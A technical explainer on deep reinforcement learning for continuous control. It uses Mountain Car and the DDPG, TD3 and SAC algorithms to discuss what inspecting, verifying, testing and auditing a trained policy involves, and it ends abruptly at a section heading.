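# Inspecting, verifying and auditing deep reinforcement learning policies for continuous control

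## What is a continuous-control policy, and what does it mean to inspect or audit one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the outcome, and changes its behaviour to score higher. In deep reinforcement learning, the behaviour comes from a neural network, which is a large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers use the method to train controllers for physical systems. The network takes in measurements, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, and puts out commands, such as a torque for each motor. Such a controller can work well even when its developers cannot state the rule it follows, which makes it hard to decide whether to let it run a machine.

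Researchers describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the system is in some *state* and the controller takes an *action*. The system then moves to a new state, and the controller receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *dynamics* of the system are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to either one action or a probability distribution over actions. The designer writes the reward, physics or a simulator supplies the dynamics, and training produces the policy.

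A policy is trained to maximize the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) uses γ = 0.99, so a reward of 100 that is 100 steps away counts for about 37. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action there and following the policy from then on.

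When there are only a few possible actions, such as the buttons of a video game, a program can estimate the Q-value of each and choose the action with the highest. Torques are real numbers, so they can't all be listed. Allowing only a few settings per motor would make a list possible, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Lillicrap and colleagues give the example of an arm with seven joints, where three settings per joint make 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Eleven settings would make more than 19 million. Limiting the settings also loses the information that two nearly equal torques have nearly equal effects. Searching the continuous range for the best action at every step is too slow with a large network. Their algorithm, DDPG, therefore trains an actor network to output the action directly, with the help of a critic network that estimates Q-values.

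### Mountain Car with continuous force

In Mountain Car, which Andrew Moore introduced in his 1990 doctoral thesis, a car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right with an engine too weak to drive straight up. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, part of an open-source library of practice tasks, specifies the version with a real-valued force. The state has two numbers. Position runs from −1.2 to 0.6, with the valley floor at about −0.52 and the goal at 0.45, and velocity runs from −0.07 to 0.07. The action is one number, from −1 (full force left) to 1 (full force right). At each step the simulator computes:

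```
new velocity = velocity + 0.0015 × force − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)
new position = position + new velocity
```

It clips values to their permitted ranges, and the car stops if it hits a wall at either end. An episode, meaning one attempt, begins with the car at rest between −0.6 and −0.4 and ends when the car reaches the goal or after 999 steps. Only the starting position is random.

The force term represents the engine, and the cosine term represents gravity. At full force, the engine adds 0.0015 to the velocity per step, while gravity subtracts up to 0.0025, so gravity is stronger than the engine between positions −0.31 and 0.31. A car that starts on the valley floor and pushes right at full force stalls near −0.05 and rolls back. In every successful run, the car must therefore spend some steps driving left, away from the goal, to climb the left slope and come down with enough speed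 to get over the hill.

The reward is −0.1 times the square of the force at each step, plus 100 on arrival. Before discounting, a policy that pushes at full force for 999 steps and never arrives collects −99.9, one that does nothing collects 0, and one that arrives after 100 steps at full force collects 90. Until the car first reaches the goal during training, doing nothing earns the highest return observed. The reward is a design choice, not part of the physics. According to the wiki page *MountainCarContinuous v0*, the task differs from Moore's version in its reward function.

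Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* has the same valley but only three possible actions, so three Q-values cover every action in a given state. When the action is a real-valued force, each state instead has a curve of Q-values over the possible forces. Both tasks are tiny by robotics standards. The two-legged walker on which Lillicrap and colleagues tested their algorithm has 18 state variables and six torques.

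### Five activities and the question each answers

*Inspecting* a policy means examining how it determines actions across all the states it may encounter. An inspector can read the weights, record the network's internal signals while it runs, or plot the force against position and velocity.

*Explaining* is narrower. It means saying why the policy took a particular action in a particular state. Suppose the car is at −0.5, moving left at 0.01 per step, and the policy pushes left with force 0.8. An explanation might be that velocity mattered far more than position, or that the force would have pointed right had the car been moving right. In the literature, the word has a wider meaning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) notes that the field has no agreed classification, and sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of steps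 or a whole policy. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) sorts instead by whether the explanation points to an input, a moment in the run, a piece of training data or the model itself. It also describes the usual way to check fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches what the network does. Researchers disturb the inputs or steps that the explanation marks as important and see whether performance drops.

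*Verifying* a policy means determining whether a property holds for every input in a set. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines the simplest form of the problem using the network f, a set X of inputs, and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The network violates the property if any input in X gives an output in Y. For Mountain Car, X could be all states with position between −0.6 and −0.4 and the car moving left faster than 0.02, and Y could be all forces to the right. A proof that the property holds would cover every state in X, including those nobody has simulated.

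That property concerns one decision at a time. The property "from every permitted start, the car reaches the goal within 999 steps" concerns the closed loop, in which the policy moves the car and the car's new state feeds back into the policy. Proving it requires the dynamics as well as the network. Good behaviour at each step does not guarantee it, because small errors can add up over a long run, as Marzari and colleagues point out. Any proof covers only the stated property.

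*Testing* checks whether the policy fails on particular runs. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case as a starting state plus a key that fixes every random choice in the simulator. A test oracle then marks the resulting run as pass or fail. For Mountain Car, the obvious oracle checks whether the car reaches the goal within 999 steps. A thousand passes are evidence about a thousand starting positions, and there are too many states to test them all. A failure can also mislead, because the test may be impossible to pass. The paper counts a test as informative only if some sequence of actions could pass it. An oracle that required arrival within ten steps would fail every possible policy, since the speed limit lets the car cover at most 0.7 in that time and the nearest start is 0.85 from the goal.

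*Auditing* means having an outsider check the developer's claims against evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's records, technology, activities and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Their definition is meant for the makers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, but it fits a controller just as well. A developer might claim that the policy in the product is the one it tested, that it was trained on the published reward, and that it succeeded from each of 1,000 random starts. An auditor would want the weights, the reward code and the test records, and would probably rerun some of the tests.

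Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming any specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run consumed, whereas Marzari and colleagues use it to mean a guarantee about a network's behaviour. In what follows, "verifying" means proving that a property holds over a set of inputs, and "auditing" means checking claims.

Success at inspecting, verifying or auditing a policy does not guarantee success at the other two. A solver can prove that a network has some property even if nobody understands how the network works. A policy that fails often can still pass an honest audit if its developer made only modest claims about it.

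### Interpretable policies and explanations after the fact

People can gain some understanding of a policy by building one that is readable or by training an unreadable one and studying it afterwards. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, treat interpretability as an intrinsic property of a model and explainability as an operation performed after the model exists. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already made much the same distinction for machine learning in general, while noting that it is not absolute. *TREX* (2026) still uses it, with decision trees and short programs as examples of models that are readable by design.

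In Mountain Car, a policy that always pushes at full force in the direction the car is already moving gets the car up the hill. This rule is readable and so short that its side effects are easy to work out too. A car that starts to the left of the valley floor rolls right, stalls, comes back with the engine now pushing left, and hits the wall at position −1.2 before its successful run. Anyone with the car's two equations of motion can find this out without running the simulator, and can then change the rule if they want to avoid the wall.

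Reading an explanation of a trained network is less reliable than reading the policy itself, because the explanation is separate from the policy and may misdescribe it. The one-sentence rule might match a network's choices in 95% of states but miss the states where the network fails. A readable policy avoids this problem because the text people read is what drives the car.

"Readable" has several senses. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through it by hand and arrive at its output, and *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. It has *algorithmic transparency* if the properties of its training method, such as convergence, are well understood. These properties are not well understood for deep networks, as Glanois and colleagues noted in the 2021 version of their survey. They also noted there that no type of model is inherently simulatable,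 since nobody can work through an enormously deep decision tree by hand, but a person may be able to work through a network with a few hidden units. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) likewise counts decision trees as simulatable only up to a maximum depth.

### Why two readable inputs do not make a readable network

Position and velocity are easy to understand, but a network with only these two inputs may still be hard to follow because of its size. Lillicrap and colleagues gave their networks two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units whenever the input was a short list of measurements, even for tasks such as the pendulum, whose physics has two state variables. An actor of that shape for Mountain Car has 121,801 weights and biases, of which only 1,200 belong to the layer that receives position and velocity.

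Each of the 400 units in that layer multiplies position by one number and velocity by another, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. But a weighted sum of position and velocity has no name in physics, and each of the 300 units in the next layer mixes 400 such quantities. In the terms above, the inputs are intelligible but the parts are not, and no one could do the calculation by hand in a reasonable time. Intelligible inputs are only one of the three things that Glanois and colleagues say an interpretable system needs. The others are intelligible models of the dynamics and reward, and an intelligible decision rule.

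Low dimension does let the whole policy fit in one picture. A grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities takes only 10,000 evaluations of the network, whereas a grid with 100 values for each of the walker's 18 state variables would take 10³⁶. Even for Mountain Car, the picture records outputs only at the grid points, and the force could in principle behave differently between them. Predicting where the car ends up also requires the dynamics, and the picture does not show why training put the switch from left to right where it did.

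### What an inspector might hold

A training run leaves behind, or could leave behind, a good deal more than the network that ends up in the machine.

| Object | What it contains | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The network that maps states to actions | Ships with the machine |
| Critic or critics | Estimates of the return for each state and action | The machine does not need them; they survive if the developer saves them |
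| Replay buffer | Recorded transitions (state, action, reward, next state) from which training draws | Often deleted when training ends |
| Reward code | The definition of success used in training | Stays with the developer |
| Simulator | The dynamics used in training | Stays with the developer; the real system takes its place |
| Seeds | The numbers that fix the random choices of a run | Cheap to keep, easy to lose |
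| Checkpoints | Saved weights at moments during training | As many as the developer chose to save |
| Logs | Returns, settings, errors and test results over time | At the developer's discretion |

Only the actor is kept after training because nothing else is needed to choose actions. In DDPG, the critic is used only for training updates, and the algorithm adds random noise to the actions only for exploration. However, the actor's weights alone may not be enough to reproduce the policy. The DDPG networks rescale their inputs and internal signals using running averages from training, so a file without those averages defines a different policy.

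Some of the other objects are incomplete even when a developer keeps them. The DDPG buffer holds a million transitions and then drops the oldest to make room for new ones, so after a run of 2.5 million steps, the longest that Lillicrap and colleagues allowed, the first 1.5 million are gone. Logs can also go out of date. *DreamTest* (2026), a paper on finding failures in trained controllers, points out that a failure recorded during training is a failure of the policy at that moment, and the finished policy may handle the same situation without trouble. The remedy is to rerun each recorded case with the final policy. Seeds matter because both the starting weights and the states the learner visits are random, so two runs of identical code typically give policies that behave differently.

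The terms for these degrees of access do not have fixed definitions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "black-box access" for trying inputs and observing outputs only, "white-box access" for also having the weights and internal signals, and "outside-the-box access" for having code, training data, documentation and internal test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the source code and training procedure in white-box access, but typically not the training data. The glossary of Brundage and colleagues includes the training data as well. If an audit report specifies only "white-box access", readers therefore cannot tell whether anyone examined training data such as the replay buffer.

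A customer who buys the machine and manages to read out the actor's weights can plot the policy, test the machine and try to prove properties of single decisions, all without the developer's help. But the customer can't learn directly from the weights which reward was used in training, or how many other seeds the developer discarded before this one worked.

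## How do an actor, a critic and a replay buffer produce a policy?

DDPG, by Lillicrap and colleagues, is the oldest of three related methods. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) and SAC (soft actor-critic), both from 2018, keep most of its structure and change some of the formulas. All three start from random weights and repeat a short cycle, often a million times or more. In each cycle, the controller takes one step in the simulator, and the program stores what happened and adjusts the networks using a random batch of stored steps.

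### One training cycle of DDPG

Each cycle starts when the actor, written μ, turns the state s into a force. The program adds random noise to this force before passing it to the simulator. Without the noise, the car would try only the actions the actor already chooses. Lillicrap and colleagues give the actor's last layer tiny starting weights, which keeps its first outputs close to zero, so in Mountain Car the noise would supply almost all of the early force. Their noise tends to keep the same sign for several steps, because a body with momentum barely responds to pushes that keep changing direction.

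Suppose the car is at −0.5, moving left at 0.01 per step, and the force, including noise, is −1, which is full force left. The reward is −0.1, and the equations of motion give a new position of −0.512 and a new velocity of −0.0117. The program stores this in the replay buffer as one transition (s, a, r, s′), where s′ is the next state.

It then draws 64 transitions from the buffer at random. The usual methods for training neural networks assume independent examples, but successive steps of a run are nearly identical. Random draws from a large buffer are closer to independent. With a full buffer of a million transitions and one batch per step, each transition is drawn about 64 times on average before the buffer drops it.

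Next comes the critic, written Q(s, a). Nobody knows the true Q-values, so the program computes a stand-in for each transition, called the target, and trains the critic to match it:

```
target:       y = r + γ · Q′(s′, μ′(s′))
critic loss:  L = average over the batch of (y − Q(s, a))²
```

The target adds the recorded reward to the discounted estimate for the next state. Q′ and μ′ are the target networks, slowly updated copies of the critic and the actor. DDPG can learn off-policy because the next action comes from μ′ rather than the record, so the formula still works if a much older and noisier policy chose the stored action.

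When the car reaches the goal, there is no next state to estimate, so the target is just the reward. The critic learns about the 100 points from this target, and successive updates pass them back to earlier states. An episode that stops at the 999-step limit needs different treatment because the car could have continued. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap* that treating such timeouts as real endings biases the targets by dropping future rewards that the policy could still have earned. Their program stores a flag that marks timeouts. An auditor with the training code can check how it handles them.

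The actor's turn comes after the critic's:

```
change in θ  ∝  average over the batch of  ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇θ μ(s),   at a = μ(s)
```

θ stands for the actor's weights. The first factor is how fast the critic's estimate changes with the force, and the second is how fast the force changes with each weight. Their product gives the direction to move each weight to raise the critic's estimate.

Finally, the program moves each target network a small part of the way towards the network it copies:

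```
θ′ ← τ · θ + (1 − τ) · θ′,   with τ = 0.001
```

At that rate, a target network covers half the distance to a fixed set of weights in about 690 cycles. This delay is deliberate because the critic's targets include its own estimates. Without slow copies, every adjustment to the critic would also move the targets it is supposed to match. Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning without target networks worked very poorly on many tasks.

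### TD3, and one target worked by hand

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) make three changes to DDPG in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. They train two critics and use the lower of their estimates in the target, because a single critic tends to overestimate. They add a little noise to the next action, so that a narrow, mistaken peak in the critic's estimates has less effect. They also update the actor and the target networks only once for every two critic updates, which gives the critic's error time to shrink before the next actor update.

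```
next action:  ã = μ′(s′) + ε,   ε normal with standard deviation 0.2, clipped to ±0.5
target:       y = r + γ · min( Q′₁(s′, ã), Q′₂(s′, ã) )
```

Take the transition stored above. For the next state, suppose the target actor gives a force of −0.7 and the noise adds 0.1, so ã is −0.6. The two target critics put the value of that force at 50 and 46. TD3 uses the 46:

```
y = −0.1 + 0.99 × 46 = −0.1 + 45.54 = 45.44
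```

A single critic with an estimate of 50 would have given a target of 49.40. TD3 trains both of its critics towards the same target, 45.44. If the first critic currently gives 44 for the stored state and action, its estimate is 1.44 below the target. The update raises it only slightly, because the step size is small and the same weights also have to fit the other 99 transitions in the batch.

### How the actor moves

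Suppose that in the same state, at −0.5 and moving left, the current actor outputs a force of 0.2, a gentle push to the right. The first critic, the only one used to update TD3's actor, estimates a value of 42.0 for that force and 42.2 for a force of 0.1. The slope is therefore about −2 per unit of force, so pushing harder to the right lowers the estimate. The update moves each weight in the direction that reduces the force. Afterwards the actor might output 0.199 in this state. Many such steps can turn a push to the right into a push to the left, provided the slope stays negative and the other states in the batches do not move the weights in the opposite direction.

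The actor's update uses only the state from a stored transition, not the action or the reward. The reward affects the actor only through the critic. If all the critic's estimates were 500 too high, the actor's update would be the same, because the slopes would be unchanged. A critic can also be accurate at the stored actions and still slope the wrong way at the actor's current action, because its loss compares estimates with targets only at stored actions. Accurate return predictions are therefore not enough to show that the critic moved the actor in the right direction. On their harder tasks, Lillicrap and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were less accurate but the policies still performed well.

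Training adjusts the actor only at states from the buffer, which some earlier version of the policy reached. A plot of the force over all positions and velocities also includes states that no run can produce. For example, the car cannot be at position 0.4 and moving left at 0.07, because the episode ends at 0.45 and the car has no room to gain that speed. The actor's output at such states is a side effect of fitting it to other states.

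### SAC's random policy

SAC's actor outputs a mean m(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) instead of a single force. The program draws a number from the normal distribution with that mean and spread, then squashes it into the range from −1 to 1 with the function tanh:

```
u = m(s) + σ(s) · ε,   ε from a standard normal distribution
a = tanh(u)
log π(a|s) = log N(u; m(s), σ(s)²) − log(1 − tanh²(u))
```

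π(a|s) is the probability density of force a in state s, N is the normal density, and the last term corrects for the squashing. With several motors, the logarithms add up over the motors. The actor now supplies its own exploration, so the program adds no separate noise.

Training also rewards randomness. SAC maximizes the expected sum of r + α · H, where H, the *entropy*, is the average of −log π(a|s) and grows as the distribution spreads out. The weight α, known as the temperature, sets how much randomness is worth compared with reward. The term appears in both updates:

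```
target:      y = r + γ · [ min( Q′₁(s′, a′), Q′₂(s′, a′) ) − α · log π(a′|s′) ],   a′ drawn from π
actor loss:  average of  α · log π(a|s) − min( Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a) ),   a drawn from π
```

If the reward and the estimates of 50 and 46 stay the same, a temperature of 0.1 and a density of 0.5 at the drawn action raise the target from 45.44 to 45.51. The actor's loss still contains no reward. The actor follows the slope of the lower critic, and the entropy term keeps the actor's action distribution from narrowing too far.

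The right temperature depends on the size of the rewards. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the method with a fixed temperature, reports that small rewards led to nearly uniform behaviour and large ones to nearly deterministic behaviour. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged in ordinary reinforcement learning, but changes it when the temperature is fixed, so an auditor of such a run needs the scale of the reward as well as its formula. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) adjusts the temperature α during training to keep the average entropy near a target, which is set to the negative of the number of action components. Mountain Car has one action component, so its target is −1, the entropy of a uniform draw from an interval of forces about 0.37 wide.

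The three methods also differ in their target networks. SAC has no target actor, so *SACn* (2025) counts five networks in it: one policy, two critics and two target critics.

| Setting | DDPG | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks during training | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Exploration | Drifting noise added to the action | Independent noise added to the action | Random draw from the policy |
| Transitions per batch | 64 | 100 | 256 |
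| Units in the two hidden layers | 400 and 300 | 400 and 300 | 256 and 256 |
| Target-network rate τ | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Haarnoja and colleagues prove that an idealized form of SAC, with finitely many actions and exact Q-values, converges to the best policy it can represent. The proof does not cover SAC with neural networks, and Lillicrap and colleagues note that DDPG has no convergence guarantee either, because it uses neural networks. A completed training run is therefore not evidence that the policy is the best one, or even close to it.

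### The trained policy and the deployed policy

With DDPG and TD3, the machine runs the actor without exploration noise, as μ(s). SAC's actor outputs a distribution, so the machine could draw actions at random, but it usually applies tanh(m(s)) instead. In a test on a simulated four-legged robot, *Soft Actor-Critic* reports generally higher returns with this deterministic action than with random draws. However, the deterministic action is not necessarily the best one, because training optimized the random policy and rewarded it for entropy.

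The action tanh(m(s)) is the median of the distribution, although papers often describe it as the mean or the most likely action. Squashing shifts the peak of the distribution, which is why *TAAC* (2021) uses the term "approximate mode". With m = 0 and σ = 1, for example, the median force is zero, but the most likely forces are about −0.96 and 0.96, and zero is the least likely force between them. If the actor gave this m and σ for a car at rest at the bottom of the valley, random draws would start the car moving, but always using tanh(m(s)) would leave it there forever.

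*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) constructs a worst-case problem for policies trained with added noise. In this problem, the parameters that are best with noise do worse than the best noiseless policy when the noise is turned off, and the gap is at least proportional to the noise's standard deviation. This doesn't show that the loss is large in practice, and removing the randomness helped SAC on the four-legged robot. But a developer can't assume that the deployed policy will earn the returns logged during training.

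An audit therefore has to state which policy it examined. This matters especially for proofs. A normal distribution gives some probability to every interval of numbers, so a SAC policy that draws its actions at random can produce forces anywhere between −1 and 1 in every state. A property such as "never pushes right in these states" cannot hold for that policy, but it may well hold for tanh(m(s)).

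A policy's behavior also depends on the code around the actor. Sabatini and colleagues rescale each output to the range of the joint it controls, so the same weights with different joint limits would move the robot differently.

### A small actor and a large critic in a fusion experiment

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) used a policy of this kind to control a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The policy set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. They trained it in a simulator with a replay buffer and MPO, another actor-critic algorithm.

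The time limit applied only to the actor, so the team made it a plain network with three hidden layers. The critic could be much larger, and it had a memory of earlier measurements, which helped it infer the plasma's state and account for delays. Because the simulator was known to be inaccurate in some conditions, the team ended any training run that entered them, so that the policy learned to avoid them.

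After training, they compiled the actor into a program for the tokamak's control system and ran it without further tuning. A conventional controller started each experiment and handed control to the actor at a set time. In a test that changed the plasma's current, shape and position, the root-mean-square shape error was 0.75 cm, against a goal of 2 cm.

A small actor is easier to inspect and verify, but it can perform worse. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) shrank SAC's actor on simulated control tasks, in the extreme case to 1% of its usual weights, and returns fell on every task. Much of the drop came from the data, because the actor also determines which transitions enter the buffer, and small actors explored less. When they trained the smallest actor on transitions collected by a full-sized one, it generally did better, so some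 of the small networks could represent better policies than they had learned from their own data.

### From one simulator to thousands

In 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues used SAC to teach a small four-legged robot to walk without a simulator, in about two hours and 160,000 steps. Most legged robots are now trained in simulators that run thousands of copies of a robot at once on a graphics processor. The standard algorithm there is PPO, which is on-policy, meaning that it learns only from data the current policy has just collected and discards that data after each update. An auditor of a PPO policy should therefore not expect to find a replay buffer.

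Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, adapted TD3 to these simulators. They used batches of 32,768 transitions, more than 300 times the original size, and a *distributional* critic, which estimates the probabilities of different returns instead of a single expected return. For example, it might give an 80% chance of 60 and a 20% chance of 10, which averages to 50. FastTD3 solved a range of tasks from a simulated humanoid set in under three hours on one processor. Earlier methods had failed to solve many of the tasks in that set in 48 hours. The team then ran a policy on a real Booster T1 humanoid with its arms and waist fixed. To their knowledge, this was the first documented use of a policy trained with an off-policy method on a full-size humanoid.

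They also found that the reward alone does not determine how a robot moves. With a reward that other developers had tuned for PPO, PPO produced a natural walk in simulation, while FastTD3 produced abrupt arm movements that made the policy unfit for a real robot. Stronger penalties fixed this for FastTD3 but made the PPO-trained robot walk too slowly. An auditor's approval of a reward function therefore applies to one algorithm at most. The software also lets the critic use information from the simulator that the actor does not receive, so anyone who queries such a critic later will need the simulator to supply its inputs.

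FastSAC, which applies the same recipe to SAC, was unstable at first. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) stabilized it in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*. Both FastSAC and FastTD3 then learned to walk on rough ground, under random pushes, in 15 minutes on one graphics card. The policies controlled all the joints and worked on real Unitree G1 and Booster T1 robots. A real G1 also performed a dance lasting more than two minutes using a FastSAC policy.

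One of the changes was to average the two critics' estimates instead of taking the lower one. In the worked example, averaging gives −0.1 + 0.99 × 48 = 47.42, while TD3's rule gives 45.44. An auditor therefore has to read the code to reconstruct the targets, because the algorithm's name is not enough.

Work from 2026 mostly refines these methods. Sabatini and colleagues got SAC to match PPO on seven simulated legged robots, using the rewards designed for PPO. Besides correcting the timeouts, they started with small random movements around the robot's default pose and computed each target from the rewards of several steps instead of one. *FastDSAC* (2026), a newer variant of SAC for humanoids, still cites FastTD3 and FastSAC as the recent methods for training at this scale.

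Some control engineers prefer to fit a model of the system's dynamics first and then optimize the controller with it. Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026) do this for electric vehicles in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning*. On two tasks, their method saved more energy than two well-known actor-critic methods and needed at most a hundredth of the time steps. It requires knowing the general form of the dynamics and, in their tests, the route, so the comparison is less informative for a humanoid on rough ground.

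Training can also continue after the policy is deployed on hardware. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) takes policies trained in simulation and trains them further, mainly with SAC, on a race car, a robot arm and a four-legged robot. Each update changes the actor's weights, so a proof or test completed before deployment may describe a policy that the machine no longer runs.

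## Why is the resulting behaviour hard to trace to one part of the training?

If a trained policy pushes the car left in some state, an inspector may want to know which part of the training is responsible. The actor's weights determine the force, but the critic's slopes guided the updates to those weights, the critic learned from transitions in the buffer, and earlier versions of the actor produced those transitions. The actor, the data and the critic therefore form a feedback loop. Mastikhina and colleagues note that the actor also influences the critic by supplying the next action in every target, so a change in the actor alters what the critic learns even from old data.

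Suppose that early in a Mountain Car run, exploration noise carries the car up the left slope, and it then rolls down and reaches the goal. The critic learns high values along that route, and the actor moves towards it. Most new transitions in the buffer then come from attempts that start to the left, so the critic gets little data to correct its estimates for attempts that start to the right. In another run, the first success might begin with a push to the right, and training could settle on that route instead. An inspector explaining the leftward start could cite the noise, the reward for arrival, the critic's estimates or the missing data, but none of these explains it without the others.

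Mastikhina and colleagues tested how the data an actor trains on affects its policy. They trained a full-sized actor on exactly the stream of transitions that a smaller actor had collected in its own run. The smaller the collecting actor, the worse the full-sized one performed, so a network can learn a poor policy because of the limits of the network that collected its data. The smallest actor generally benefited from a full-sized actor's data, but sometimes did worse when it trained only on that data. The team suspects this reflects a known difficulty of learning passively from another learner's experience.

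### How selection turns random errors into overestimates

Suppose five forces are equally good in some state, each with a true Q-value of 50, and the critic's estimate for each has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the largest of the five errors averages about 1.16. If a program picks the force with the highest estimate, that estimate will therefore average about 51.16. The average overestimate is about 0.56 with two forces and 1.54 with ten.

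All five forces are equally good here, so it doesn't matter which one is chosen, but the error in the estimate enters the target for the previous state and spreads backwards from there. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a critic's estimate equals the expected discounted sum of future rewards, each shifted by the error the updates have left at that step. If every step adds 0.1 too much, the estimate is about 6.3 too high with 100 steps to go. In Mountain Car, an error of 0.1 per step is as large as the penalty for pushing at full force.

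The actor in DDPG does not pick from a list, so it is less obvious that it selects errors too. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that it does, under some assumptions. They compare two small updates from the same starting policy. Policy A results from following the critic's slope, and policy B from following the slope of the true Q-values, which nobody knows in practice:

```
critic's estimate for A  ≥  critic's estimate for B    (A climbed the critic's slope)
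critic's estimate for B  ≥  true value of B            (assumption)
true value of B          ≥  true value of A            (B climbed the true slope)
```

Together, the three lines mean that if the critic does not underestimate B on average, its estimate for A is at least as high as A's true value. This overestimation also occurred when DDPG was trained on two simulated walking tasks, where the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the discounted returns from 1,000 actual episodes.

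The critic's errors tend to be largest for actions that the buffer does not contain. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) show this in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a toy problem that has a single state, an action between −5 and 5, and a reward that peaks at −2 and 2. They filled SAC's buffer with actions between −3 and 0 and collected no more data. With a temperature of 0.1, the critic overestimated actions outside the recorded range, but the policy still settled on the peak at −2 because it rarely sampled such actions. With a temperature of 0.15, the policy sampled more widely. The critic's estimates for unrecorded actions then diverged upwards, and the policy drifted right, away from both peaks. Only the temperature differed between the two runs, but it caused the failure through the critic's errors on actions missing from the buffer.

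In ordinary training, the policy would try the overrated actions, and their poor results would enter the buffer and lower the estimates. Underestimates lack this correction because the policy seldom takes actions with low estimates, so the buffer gains little evidence that those actions are better than estimated.

Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimates because the actor's updates do not spread them, so TD3 uses the lower of two critics' estimates. In the example with five forces, suppose a second critic has independent errors of the same size. The first critic overestimates the force it scores highest by 1.16 on average, the second critic's error for that force averages zero, and the lower of the two estimates is about 0.10 too low on average. Real critics learn from the same buffer and targets, so their errors are partly correlated and taking the minimum corrects less of the overestimate.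 Underestimates also carry a risk, because if the critic underrates the only route to the goal, the policy may never try it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the usual view that underestimation is less dangerous because it may only slow improvement.

### Sixty-four versions of SAC

Researchers have proposed many additions to SAC for such problems, often testing them on a narrow set of tasks. In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them in combination. They sorted them into three families of three and used at most one from each, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 designs.

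| Family | Options besides "none" | Problem it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | The lower of two critics; two methods that adjust the degree of pessimism during training | Overestimation |
| Network | Layer normalization; spectral normalization; weight decay | Overfitting to the stored data |
| Plasticity | Periodic resets of the weights; a different activation function; a different optimizer | Loss of the ability to learn new things |

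Layer normalization rescales the signals in a layer to a standard average and spread. Spectral normalization limits how much a layer can stretch its input, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. The team ran every design with 10 seeds on 14 simulated tasks, with 2 or 16 updates per simulator step, for a total of nearly 18,000 training runs. Half the tasks came from a suite of mostly walking and running tasks, and half used a robot arm. To measure overestimation, the team compared the critic's estimates with the returns of actual runs.

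Layer and spectral normalization reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose. Layer normalization was essential on two simulated-dog tasks that are very hard for SAC, but did very poorly on the robot-arm tasks. Taking the lower of two critics helped with locomotion but hurt performance considerably on the arm tasks. Weight decay did little alone but worked well with resets. Resets were meant to preserve plasticity but also changed overestimation and overfitting.

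Statisticians call such effects interactions, meaning that what one part does depends on which others are present. An inspector who knows only that a run used weight decay cannot generally tell from the study how it affected the policy. The best predictor of low returns also varied by task. It was overestimation on both groups of tasks overall, but the size of the critic's gradients was a better predictor on the dog tasks. Nauman and colleagues suggest that overestimation becomes a good predictor only after more basic learning problems are gone.

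Their study covers only SAC, and only tasks whose inputs are direct measurements of the body. Later work has not found one rule that explains its results. *ADDQ* (2025) compared ways of combining critics in a distributional version of SAC, and taking the lower of two estimates clearly worked best on its simulated robots. That may be compatible with the 64-design study, in which taking the minimum hurt performance mainly when the design already included network normalization or resets. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces overestimation to uncertainty in the training targets and corrects it with a penalty based on their variance. *Beyond Isolation* (August 2026) again investigates how additions to SAC affect one another, on 18 tasks from four benchmarks.

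Even a single setting can have effects that are hard to trace. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) studies batch normalization, which rescales a network's signals using averages over a batch. The critic can compute fresh averages each time or use stored ones. When the critic scored the current actor's actions, stored averages gave stable training, while fresh ones made performance much worse. On a simulated four-legged robot, however, stored averages also did poorly when the replay buffer was small. Someone reading only the critic's code would miss the effect of the buffer's size.

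### A small actor may need a different critic

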